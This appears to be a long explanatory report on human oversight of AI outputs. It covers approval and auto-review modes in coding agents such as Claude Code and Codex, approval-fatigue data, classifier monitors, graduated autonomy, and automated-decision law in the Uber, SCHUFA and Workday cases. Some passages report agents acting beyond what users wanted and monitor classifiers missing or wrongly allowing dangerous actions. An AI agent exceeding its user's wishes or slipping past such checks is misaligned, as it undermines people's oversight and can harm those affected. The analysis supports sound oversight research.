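Organizations can test reviewers by adding invented cases to the real ones. Airport security does this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons or other threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. The EDPS expects such tests to keep people alert when real errors are rare, although it gives no figures for the effect. An employer could add an invented applicant with six years of relevant experience and a score of 40, and see whether the recruiter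 advances him despite the low score. The employer would have to remove the invented applicant before he took up an interview slot.

This test also lets the employer correct the error rate found in the random sample. If reviewers catch half of the errors, they will find about 43 of the 86 in the month's sample and conclude that 7% of rejections are wrong, when the true figure is 14%. With four seeded cases a day, the employer has 80 results after a month, enough to estimate the catch rate to within about 11 percentage points and use it to correct the 7%.

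Seeded cases are less clear-cut in hiring than in airport screening, because experienced recruiters can disagree about an applicant, whereas an X-ray image either contains a gun or doesn't. The team can also plant only the kinds of error it has thought of. If managers use the results to punish recruiters, the recruiters may override more proposals, including correct ones, to be safe.

The sample and the seeded cases take 2 hours and 50 minutes a day, which leaves time to check another 110 proposed rejections. A person would therefore consider 140 of the 420, and the other 280 applicants would be rejected without anyone reading their files. The ICO gives employers a choice between meaningful human involvement for every candidate and the safeguards for automated decisions, so these 280 would need the safeguards.

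## Human approval of actions by AI agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a code repository. A recruiter might ask one to arrange interviews with four applicants. It would check her calendar, read the applicants' emails, draft four invitations and send them, which could easily take 30 steps. With the scoring tool, she had one proposal per applicant to approve. The agent could stop for her approval at any of the 30 steps, but most of them, such as opening the calendar, aren't worth her time to review.

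Most of the published evidence concerns coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and run software. Software engineering made up nearly half of the roughly one million agent actions sampled for Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

### What happens at a request

Suppose the agent has drafted the first invitation and proposes to send it. The software around the model holds the email and shows the recruiter the recipient and the text. If she allows it once, the software sends the email and asks again before sending the second invitation. If she chooses to always allow it, the software stores a rule and sends the other three without asking, and the rule may also cover every email next month. If she refuses, the agent has to find another way to continue or ask her what she wants.

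According to Anthropic, Claude Code itself, not the model, enforces permission rules. Telling the agent "don't email applicants" influences what it tries to do, but the software would still let the email through if a stored rule allowed it.

A user's ability to judge an agent's action is limited by what the approval request shows. She can judge an invitation by reading it, but a developer is often shown a line of code to be run on his computer and may not know what it does. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, an account of OpenAI's own experience, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) write that users approve commands they don't fully understand because they lack the expertise, are tired of reviewing, or both.

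### From approving every step to watching

Both products let users choose how often the agent stops. The same model can therefore play different roles:

| What the person does | What runs without another yes | Role of the AI output |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each step | Little beyond routine reading | Human approval |
| Approves a plan | The steps of the plan, if she chooses | Human approval of the plan, automated decisions within it |
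| Answers "always allow" | Every later action of that kind | Automated decision |
| Watches and interrupts | Everything until she steps in | Automated decision with a chance to veto |

Claude Code has modes that match most of these rows, according to Anthropic's documentation. In Manual mode, the agent stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In plan mode, it explores the project and writes a plan, and normally can't edit the code until the user approves the plan. The user can then choose to approve each edit as well or let the agent make edits without asking. Another mode accepts all edits inside the project folder, including deletions, for developers who prefer to review changes afterwards. In auto mode, a second AI model called a classifier reviews actions in the user's place. A bypass mode skips almost all checks.

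In Codex, a sandbox limits the agent's access to files and the network, and an approval policy determines when it must stop and ask for approval, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Under the strictest of the common policies that OpenAI lists, Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set. Under another, it asks only when it needs to go beyond the sandbox, and under a third it never asks. The user can also have a second agent review these requests. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this doesn't change the sandbox or the approval policy.

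An action that only a second model approves is still an automated decision. A person can also approve a plan without seeing the details of each action. For example, a recruiter who approves "invite the four applicants for next week" hasn't seen the times or the wording of the invitations. Watching an agent work lets her intervene only in actions that take a while. She can stop it halfway through reorganising 400 files, but an email is sent too quickly for her to stop it.

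A user's role in approving an agent's actions can change without the user doing anything. When auto mode was new, Claude Code asked before every file change and command by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans. Anthropic has since extended it to terminal sessions on all plans, though customers who use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy rules still start in Manual mode. Users who had picked another default kept it, but someone who had never opened the settings went from approving commands to having a classifier review them.

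### How often users say yes

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. By contrast, users reject 39% of plans.

Many users turn off some or all of the requests. As of June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of the rules were broad enough to cover practically any command. About 62% had used the bypass mode or answered "don't ask again" to a command at least once, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Trębacz and her colleagues found similar habits inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of Codex users pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which can start almost any program.

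Automatic approval also becomes more common with experience. In the February data from Anthropic, people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Over the same range, users went from interrupting the agent in about 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. The company interprets this as experienced users moving from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in.

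That's plausible, but users don't always interrupt an agent to stop a harmful action. They most often did so to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. These figures don't show how many harmful actions users stopped, or how many they noticed too late.

A second agent can review requests that would otherwise go to a person. In an illustrative snapshot of internal use at OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues counted 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone in manual mode. The reviewing agent approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and only three cases reached the user. These ratios depend on the sandbox and the kind of work, so many more cases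 might reach the user at another company.

### Does a 97% approval rate mean nobody is reading?

If 194 of 200 requests are harmless, a careful user will approve 97% of the 200. Like the recruiter's agreement rate with the scoring tool, an approval rate doesn't show which requests should have been refused. Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably safe but suspects that many users approve them by reflex. Users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that the same people do push back when they have something substantial to judge. But rejecting a plan is also the ordinary way to ask for changes to it, so the 39% includes requests for edits and isn't directly comparable with the rejection rate for actions.

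Better evidence comes from an experiment the company commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and partway through, a request to run a clearly dangerous command replaced the one on the screen. Approving the command did not run it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests.

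The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so developers at work may well be more careful. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. The fall from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, though people who got through 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start. It would be hard to explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89% this way, but the exact percentages probably won't apply to other products.

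Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. But users weren't assigned to a mode, and they may choose manual approval for riskier work. A model graded the harm, and the comparison covered only accounts that had agreed to share their data.

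All these figures come from companies that sell agents and gain if users accept fewer interruptions. Simon Willison, a software developer with no such product, still finds it clear that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe (Willison, 2026). He also points out that auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic itself says that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every request carefully.

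### Where developers draw the line

Usage data show what people click, which may differ from what they want. In open questions about each area of their work, Choudhuri and colleagues asked the 448 Microsoft developers where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years and what they didn't want it to handle. Splitting the answers by task gave 1,535 responses.

Three AI models from different companies then coded each response separately, following fixed rules. They assigned the highest level of autonomy the developer would tolerate on the five-level scale, so "write the tests, but I approve them" counted as level 3 however enthusiastic the rest of the answer was. The final label was the one that at least two models chose. Two researchers recoded the answers of 67 participants by hand, and their labels closely matched the models' (weighted kappas of 0.92 and 0.95,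 where 1 is perfect agreement).

The median accepted level of automation was 3, at which AI produces the work and a person must approve it before it takes effect. About 74% of responses were at that level or lower, 10% were at the level where AI goes ahead unless someone vetoes it, and 16% were at full automation.

The level developers accepted depended heavily on the task. The median was level 3 for coding, testing and infrastructure, but level 2, where AI only suggests, for design and planning and for work such as mentoring and communication. Compared with coding, the odds of accepting a higher level were 67% higher for testing, review and security, and 67% lower for mentoring and similar work. One developer who refused AI mentoring explained that "relationships are important".

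Three feelings about a task also predicted where developers stopped, at different points on the scale:

- Accountability mattered at the step from suggesting to producing the work. Developers who felt one standard deviation more accountable for a task had 18% lower odds of letting AI produce it.
- Identity mattered at the step where approval becomes optional. The odds of giving up the final say were 22% lower for tasks that developers identified with more strongly, again by one standard deviation.
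- Demands pushed the other way at that same step, raising the odds by 20%.

These effects are modest. If a developer had a 26% chance of making approval optional, identifying more with the task would lower it to about 21%, while a more demanding task would raise it to 30%. The increase is more worrying for a product team, because people may be giving up approval where checking takes the most effort.

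Task type and the measured traits explained only about 7% of the variation in how much autonomy developers accepted. Adding stable differences between individual developers raised the share explained to 49%, so two people doing the same job may want different autonomy settings.

The study can't establish what caused these preferences, since it surveyed everyone only once. Of the 8,000 people invited, 1,193 responded, and 412 of those responses were excluded because the written answers had no usable content. The people who remained probably had stronger views than the rest, and they all worked for one company that promotes AI. The survey also measured what developers said they would accept, and the same developers might click "always allow" when they are busy.

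### Two hundred requests a day

Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day and a careful person would refuse two of them. At ten seconds each, answering all 200 takes 33 minutes. If the user catches 13.6% of the bad requests, as the testers did, she stops about one every four days. At the 5% rate seen after 50 requests, she stops one every ten days.

A second design asks for approval only before actions that are irreversible, external (they reach someone outside the company) or costly. Suppose that leaves 12 requests a day, including the two bad ones. Spending two minutes on each would take her 24 minutes. If she catches half of the bad ones, she stops one a day. The numbers are invented apart from the testers' rates, but a small share of serious actions is realistic, because Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agent actions in the February sample were irreversible.

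The products already sort actions in roughly this way. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit the project without a check, because developers can review and undo those edits. It sends most other actions to the classifier. When OpenAI uses Codex internally, it lets the agent contact expected websites but requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

The second design fails when the software classifies a bad action as harmless, because the user is never asked about it and so can't stop it. If this happens to a quarter of the bad actions, she stops an average of 0.75 a day instead of one, which is still much better than the 0.27 she stopped when the agent asked about everything. The second design does worse only if the software misclassifies nearly three quarters of the bad actions, or if she would otherwise have read all 200 requests properly, which would take six hours and 40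 minutes at two minutes each.

But the average doesn't show how the two approaches differ when a mistake is repeated. If the agent makes the same mistake every day and always asks for approval, a user with a 13.6% chance of noticing it each time has about a 95% chance of catching it at least once in 20 days, assuming that habit doesn't make her less likely to notice. If the software classifies the mistake as harmless, it doesn't ask her, so she has no chance to catch it at approval.

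Such mistakes could happen with the interview agent. Adding a calendar entry that looks internal may send the applicant an email. Marking an application "closed" looks reversible, but it may trigger the rejection letter. Editing a shared email template has no immediate effect on applicants, but it affects all of them the following week. In each case, the software would have to classify the action by its consequence, which can't be determined from the command's name.

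A classifier can also detect a danger and still allow the action. Anthropic tested its auto-mode classifier on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, and the classifier missed 17%. (With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.) In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the risk but wrongly counted the action as approved, for example because the user had approved something similar earlier.

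Limiting the agent's access avoids some of this. An agent that can draft emails but has no way to send them can't send one by mistake, however the software classifies the action. The recruiter then has to press "send" four times, which seems worth it.

### Autonomy that an agent has to earn

At an international AI safety meeting in Singapore in May 2026, researchers, AI companies and government institutes tried to agree on principles for overseeing AI agents. The resulting consensus, with over 100 contributors from 13 countries, starts from the view that people can't approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It calls for human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Between those points, people can monitor the agent, review its actions in batches or use other AI systems to help.

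The Singapore position also favours graduated autonomy, in which an agent starts with more approval steps and loses some as it proves reliable. Developers are supposed to base the level of autonomy on performance data, and deployers are supposed to choose the mix of oversight for their own setting. The contributors acknowledge that practices are still developing and call for more research on how people oversee agents in real use. Some contributors work for the companies whose agents the principles would govern.

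Claude Code's new default may not fit this, because a new user's first session now starts in auto mode, before the agent has done anything for her. The company could reply that testing and months of other people's use justify the change. Whether that is enough depends on how similar her work is to theirs.

The same problem arises within one workplace. Suppose the interview agent has sent 500 invitations without an error. That is decent evidence that its error rate for such invitations is below about 0.6%, but hardly any evidence about how it would handle a rejection, a pay negotiation or an applicant who asks for a wheelchair-accessible room. If the provider replaces the model, the record may no longer be good evidence even for invitations.

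Good results in programming may be an especially poor guide to other work. Developers can run code to see whether it works, but Anthropic notes that checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. An agent could therefore have a clean record in one of these fields partly because nobody noticed its errors.

A stricter version of graduated autonomy would keep a separate record for each kind of action. After 500 good invitations, the agent could send more without approval, but it would still need approval for its first rejection. Someone has to decide which actions count as the same kind. If the groups are too broad, the agent can act without approval on tasks it has never done. If they are too narrow, almost every task counts as new, and the recruiter again has to review 200 requests a day.

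## Automated decisions and their safeguards

Once the interview agent can send invitations without approval, each one is an automated decision. Few applicants will object to an invitation. But when software rejects people or cuts off their income without anyone considering the case, they need a way to find out about the decision, object to it, and have someone correct it if it is wrong.

### How an output takes effect by itself

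A threshold is often enough to automate a decision. For example, a ride-hailing platform might suspend any driver whose average over the last 100 ratings falls below 4.6 (an invented figure). If a driver has an average of 4.62 and an annoyed passenger's one-star rating replaces a five-star rating, his average falls to 4.58 and he is suspended. The passenger has in effect suspended him, and nobody at the platform has asked why she was annoyed.

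A second rule can act on the results of the first, for example by permanently closing an account after three temporary suspensions in six months. If one suspension in ten is a mistake and the mistakes are independent, 27% of drivers who reach three suspensions have had at least one by mistake. The mistakes may well not be independent, because a driver who passes the same roadworks every morning could trigger the same false alarm three times.

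Timers are easier to overlook. An approval queue might apply the proposed outcome if no reviewer responds within five days. Files that a reviewer reaches in time then get human approval, while the rest get automated decisions, which become more common in busy months. The team could instead let expired files wait, or send them to another reviewer.

A veto window can also pass without anyone reviewing the decision. For example, a 48-hour window that opens at six on Friday evening may contain no working hours. A low number of vetoes, like a high approval rate, doesn't show whether anyone reviewed the decisions.

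The people who chose these settings or trained the model never considered the driver on 4.58, so they took no part in the decision to suspend him.

### Uber's automatic suspensions

Brahim Ben Ali drove for Uber from 2015 to 2019. He told Swissinfo, in *‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’*, that Uber disconnected him without explanation after he organised protests against it. He believed an algorithm had disconnected him, but he couldn't tell from the outside, and Uber had refused or only partly met his requests for his data. He took the matter to the French data protection authority, the CNIL.

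In 2020 the CNIL received a collective complaint from a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, on behalf of 171 French Uber drivers. Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, so the Dutch data protection authority investigated. On 21 August 2026 it announced a fine of €824,990,000.

The case covers 2018 to 2022. Uber's software monitored how people drove and how passengers rated them. It temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to inflate fares or accepting trips they didn't mean to complete. It also temporarily blocked drivers with low ratings and, according to the authority, permanently blocked those whose ratings stayed low.

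The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) largely prohibits significant decisions that software makes alone. The Dutch authority found that Uber had violated this rule by automatically blocking drivers' accounts. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the authority found that people had played no part in these decisions, and that the decisions were significant because a driver with a blocked account can't take rides or earn money from them. It also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automation, which was a second violation. The authority didn't object to blocking drivers as such. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a person should have looked at the decisions first.

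Uber disputes the decision. It told the Associated Press that the authority had examined policies "discontinued years ago", and that Uber treats drivers fairly through human reviews, safeguards and a chance to appeal (Associated Press' *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (2026)). The authority agrees that the violations have stopped. Uber also said that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never closed those accounts permanently without human review (Toby Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Reuters).

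The two sides disagree about whether Uber automated permanent deactivations for low ratings. Uber told Reuters that it had never done so. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reports the company as saying only that it *no longer* does so, which would come close to admitting that it once did. But that article takes its Uber quotation from Reuters, so Sterling's Reuters version is probably more reliable.

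Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, arguing in part that few drivers were affected. It says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. This figure covers only one year and excludes drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud. The authority hasn't published its own total, so it's unclear how many drivers lost income between 2018 and 2022.

The authority calculated the fine from Uber's worldwide turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025. The fine is 1.85% of that turnover, and the legal maximum is 4%. Divided among 126 drivers, it comes to about €6.5 million each, which sounds out of proportion, but a fine based on the lost earnings of a few hundred drivers would have little effect on a company of this size. A court may now have to consider whether the fine should depend more on the number of people harmed.

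Uber has appealed, and no court had made a final decision when the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* appeared on 8 October 2026. The law firm Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) reported nothing newer on 4 November. Sterling notes that courts often reduce or reverse such fines after years of appeals. PersonalData.IO, a Swiss association that helped the drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

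### When the score is already the decision

Uber both calculated the ratings and blocked the accounts. In lending and hiring, one company often calculates a score and another acts on it. The EU Court of Justice dealt with this arrangement in its SCHUFA judgment (case C-634/21) of 7 December 2023.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that gives lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only passed on information and that its customers made the decisions.

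The Court disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all consumer loan applications. The score counted as the decision even if a bank employee signed each refusal.

The Court's main reason was that the applicant would otherwise have no way to get an explanation of her score. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, she would have to ask the bank, which doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. SCHUFA does know, but it would owe her no explanation because it hadn't decided anything. The Court left it to the German court to examine whether national law permitted this kind of scoring.

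The Court didn't specify how much reliance counts as strong. An employer could estimate its recruiters' reliance on a score by hiding it on some files, since high agreement between scores and outcomes doesn't settle the question. Suppose recruiters reject 96% of applicants who score below 60 when they can see the score, and 70% of comparable applicants when they can't. The score then accounts for 26 percentage points of rejections. If the second figure were 95%, the score would account for only 1 point. The Court didn't prescribe such a test, but a supplier that denies strong reliance could offer the results as evidence.

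Later cases involved both providers and users of credit checks. PPC Land reports that a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain how it had calculated individual scores. In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that automatically ran credit checks on customers before visiting them.

### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns the supplier's responsibility under US discrimination law, which applies whether or not a decision is automated. Workday sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, and the case now has four named plaintiffs, who claim that its screening tools disadvantage applicants because of race, sex, age and disability. They rely on disparate impact, the theory that a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal results, even if nobody intended them.

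Workday first defended itself by arguing that it isn't the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because the plaintiffs alleged that employers had delegated rejecting applicants to its software. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed people over 40 to join an age discrimination claim as a group. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she considered the main issue to be whether the system has a disparate impact on them, and thought this could be decided using common evidence, however much weight individual employers gave the recommendations. In June 2026 she let discrimination claims under Californian law go ahead, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*.

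More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request to represent potentially millions of other applicants. It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The lawsuit concerns three features, which compare a CV with the job posting, measure how well an application fits a vacancy, and find past applicants for new vacancies. Workday says that two companies built them and that each customer decides which to switch on and how to configure them. According to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, Workday says most customers never used the CV comparison. It also says that its tools consider only qualifications for the job and that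 it tests them for bias.

Lin has scheduled a hearing on the wider class for March. No court has found that the tools discriminated against anyone.

Workday has a point that the effect of a score depends on each customer's workflow, so applicants at hundreds of employers may have had very different experiences. But a single test of the model could show, for all applicants, whether it gives lower scores to people over 40 with equal qualifications. Finding out how many of them lost an interview as a result may require checking each employer separately.

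### What this means for "decision support"

A supplier can truthfully call its product decision support and still face claims like those in the SCHUFA and Workday cases. Under the SCHUFA judgment, the supplier's position depends on what customers do with the score. In the Workday case, it may depend on whether customers handed over the work of rejecting applicants. A contract term that forbids automatic rejection would give the supplier little protection if customers' recruiters turn down every low-scoring applicant without reading the application.

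The supplier therefore needs to know how customers use its scores. It could measure what share of low-scored applicants each customer rejects without anyone opening their files, and warn the customer when the share is high. Some suppliers may prefer not to collect these figures, since a plaintiff could ask for them. But under the SCHUFA test, ignorance probably wouldn't help them much, because a score is a decision if the customer draws strongly on it, whatever the supplier knew. The supplier should also be able to explain an individual score, because the employer usually can't.

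This burdens suppliers with responsibility for conduct they don't fully control. A small supplier with 50 customers can't supervise every customer's personnel department, but it can decide whether its product includes a "reject all below" button.

### What the product has to store and show

Even where the law allows an automated decision, it usually requires safeguards. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) has draft chapters on telling people about decisions, letting them make representations, human intervention and contesting the outcome. In a product, these come down to five functions:

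| Safeguard | What the person sees | What the product stores |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | What happened, when, and that software decided it | The notice and its delivery time |
| Explanation | The facts and the rule behind this outcome | Inputs, score, model version and threshold on that day |
| Chance to respond | The evidence and a place to answer it | The reply, its attachments and who read them |
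| Human review | How to ask and when to expect an answer | What the reviewer opened, the verdict and the reasons |
| Reversal | What is back in place and what isn't | Every effect that the decision set off |

In PPC Land's account of the Uber decision, a message telling a driver only that his account is inactive doesn't meet the duty to inform him about the automation.

The explanation should concern the driver's own case. He can dispute "three trips on 4 March ran 40% longer than the suggested route", but "we use trip data to detect fraud" only describes the system. The product has to save the inputs and settings at the time of the decision. If the provider updates the model in April and the driver complains in May, running his data through the new version may produce a different score, and an explanation based on that score wouldn't match the original decision. Saved inputs are also personal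 data, so the platform shouldn't keep them for longer than a challenge could reasonably take. How specific an explanation has to be, and how far trade secrets can limit it, is still unsettled, and the Dutch authority drafted 31 pages on these questions for consultation in April 2026.

If blocking the account also locks the driver out of his trip history, he can't look up the roadworks that would explain the detours, and a chance to respond may not help him. The platform should keep his trip history open to him.

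Human review on request helps only the people who ask for it, and in a survey by the Dutch authority, nearly two in five residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention. Suppose the software wrongly suspends 100 drivers, 60 know about the right, half of those use it, and the reviewer corrects 80% of the errors that reach her. She helps 24 drivers, and 76 remain wrongly suspended. A button in the suspension notice for requesting review should raise both the share of drivers who know about the right and the share of those who use it. The reviewer also needs the evidence, time and authority to correct errors.

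Reversing a suspension often takes more than switching the account back on. The suspension may have cost the driver a bonus, lowered his place in the queue for rides, and counted towards the three suspensions that close an account. Unless the product has recorded these effects, support staff will probably miss some of them. A successful challenge should also prompt a search for similar cases, since the same roadworks probably led to suspensions for other drivers who never complained.

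### Review before or after the effect

Uber says its policies include human reviews, but it doesn't say in its published statements whether a person looks at a case before or after the suspension starts. The timing matters a lot to the driver. Suppose he earns €120 a day, a review takes three days, and the software suspects him of overcharging passengers by €20 a day. Suspending him during the review would cost him €360 if he is innocent, while letting him drive would cost his passengers €60 if he is guilty.

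Let *p* be the chance that he is innocent. Suspending him first causes the smaller expected loss only if:

*p* × 360 < (1 − *p*) × 60

That holds when *p* is below about 14%, so the software would have to be right about at least 86% of the drivers it flags. A faster review reduces both losses but doesn't change the 14% threshold, because both losses grow with each day the review takes.

A euro also counts the same in these sums whoever loses it, although the platform can refund the passengers more easily than the driver can do without his income. It could withhold the disputed fares and let him keep driving. If a driver is accused of assault, however, three more days of driving could endanger passengers, so the platform has good reason to suspend him first, review the case within hours, and pay him for the lost time if the accusation turns out to be false.

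A timer can also work in the driver's favour. If the software ends a suspension after 24 hours unless a reviewer has confirmed it, a slow review has consequences for the platform, and an innocent driver whose case nobody has reviewed by then loses €120 instead of €360.

Mills & Reeve conclude from the Uber case that a person should remain available to step in when someone feels the automation has treated them unfairly. This is sound advice where the law permits the automated decision, but it wouldn't have satisfied Verdier, who wanted a person to review the matter first.

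### Openly automated or nominally human

Some decisions don't require judgement about the individual case. If a driver's licence expires at midnight, software can warn him a week ahead, suspend him when it expires and reinstate him minutes after he uploads the new one. Requiring an employee to confirm each step would only make the driver wait until morning.

Automated rules also treat similar cases the same way. The platform can test a new rule on last year's cases to see whom it would have suspended, which it can't do with 30 human reviewers. But a bad rule makes the same mistake in every similar case, and a driver can't get a more thoughtful reviewer the next time.

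The other argument for open automation is that when a decision is honestly labelled as automated, the safeguards for automated decisions apply. The job candidates marked red went without those safeguards because their employer thought its manager was deciding.

However, being honest about automation doesn't make every automated decision lawful. If Uber had told its drivers everything about the automation, it would have avoided the second violation but not the first. A company might also use openness as an excuse to dismiss its reviewers and let appeals pile up.

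An automatic alert would flag a list of 3,000 names when there are usually 300. A hurried approver might notice too, which is a reason to keep a nominal approval step, but that step makes it look as if someone considered each name.

Open automation is therefore the better design when the facts are easy to verify, the outcome is easy to undo, and a quick appeal works. A person should make the decision before it takes effect if the harm would be serious and hard to repair, or if the case may depend on something the data don't contain. Permanently closing a driver's account because of low ratings is one such case. According to Uber, there were 126 of these deactivations in Europe in 2021, so spending half an hour reviewing each would have taken 63 hours in total.

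## Where laws and AI companies' usage policies draw the lines

Suppose a recruiter reads every application, with an AI score beside it, before she decides. The UK rules on automated decisions don't apply to her rejections because they cover only decisions made by software alone. In Colorado, the employer still has to tell applicants about the tool if its score influenced the outcome. Under the EU AI Act, the tool is high-risk however carefully she reads, because the classification depends on what the provider intended the system for.

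### Was the decision solely automated?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

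Under 2018 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a single click by a recruiter is not enough to take a rejection outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The guidelines call for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. Under the SCHUFA judgment, a credit score can count as the automated decision even when a bank employee signs the refusal.

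The UK replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. The new articles don't apply to earlier decisions, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (2026). Under them, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", so the quality of the human review is part of the statutory test.

The UK rules permit more than the EU rule does. The ICO describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026). A UK employer can therefore reject applicants automatically if it provides the safeguards. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as an applicant's health information.

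The ICO expects a reviewer to have the information, competence and authority to change an outcome in time, and to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. The reviewer has to meet these criteria for every decision about a person.

Less human review may be enough when the software only reports facts. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and an HR manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement, although it doesn't mention the manager asking why the employee was late. The ICO is warier of profiling, because reviewers find it hard to explain or challenge. A system that predicts a factory worker's productivity and sets his pay for each shift makes automated decisions if nobody reviews the amounts.

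California's privacy regulations apply to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Despite the word "substantially", this means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must:

1. know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision,
2. review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision, and
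3. have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A recruiter who rejects low-scoring applicants without reading their applications fails the second requirement. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, including hiring, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must tell people about it in advance, explain on request how they used it, and usually let people opt out, except from some hiring tools.

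A 2024 draft of the regulations also covered technology whose output was a "key factor" in a person's decision. The state's privacy agency dropped that part in 2025 after businesses objected that the draft was too broad. A scoring tool that the privacy regulations don't cover can still fall under California's employment discrimination rules, which since October 2025 have expressly covered software that only facilitates a human decision.

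### Did the output influence the decision?

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It covers technology used to "materially influence" a consequential decision, meaning one about someone's access to work, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. To qualify, the technology's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully altering how someone decides.

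If the recruiter never opens the side panel that shows the score, she hasn't used the output, so the act doesn't apply. If the score of 58 helps persuade her to reject the candidate, the act does apply, even if she spent ten minutes on the CV. It's less clear whether the act applies if she sees every score but would have made the same decisions without them. Her employer could argue that the scores never affected an outcome, but the act lists scoring as one of the ways to affect an outcome, so the argument might fail.

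The act doesn't cover tools used solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. A separate provision exempts summarising if the system produces no score, ranking, recommendation or "other inference" that materially influences the decision.

A summary that leaves out an applicant's six years of night shifts would probably be exempt, even though he might not get an interview because of the omission. If the summary added "limited management experience", it would contain an inference about him, and the employer could no longer be sure it was exempt. A provider could therefore avoid the act by replacing its scores with carefully worded summaries, without reducing the tool's influence.

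Colorado's definition of meaningful human review is also unusually precise. The reviewer must be trained and have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. She must consider the relevant primary evidence that is available and not default to the system's output. She also needs enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations, the kinds of data used, and the main factors behind it. "Primary evidence" presumably means the CV and the applicant's answers, so reading a summary wouldn't be enough.

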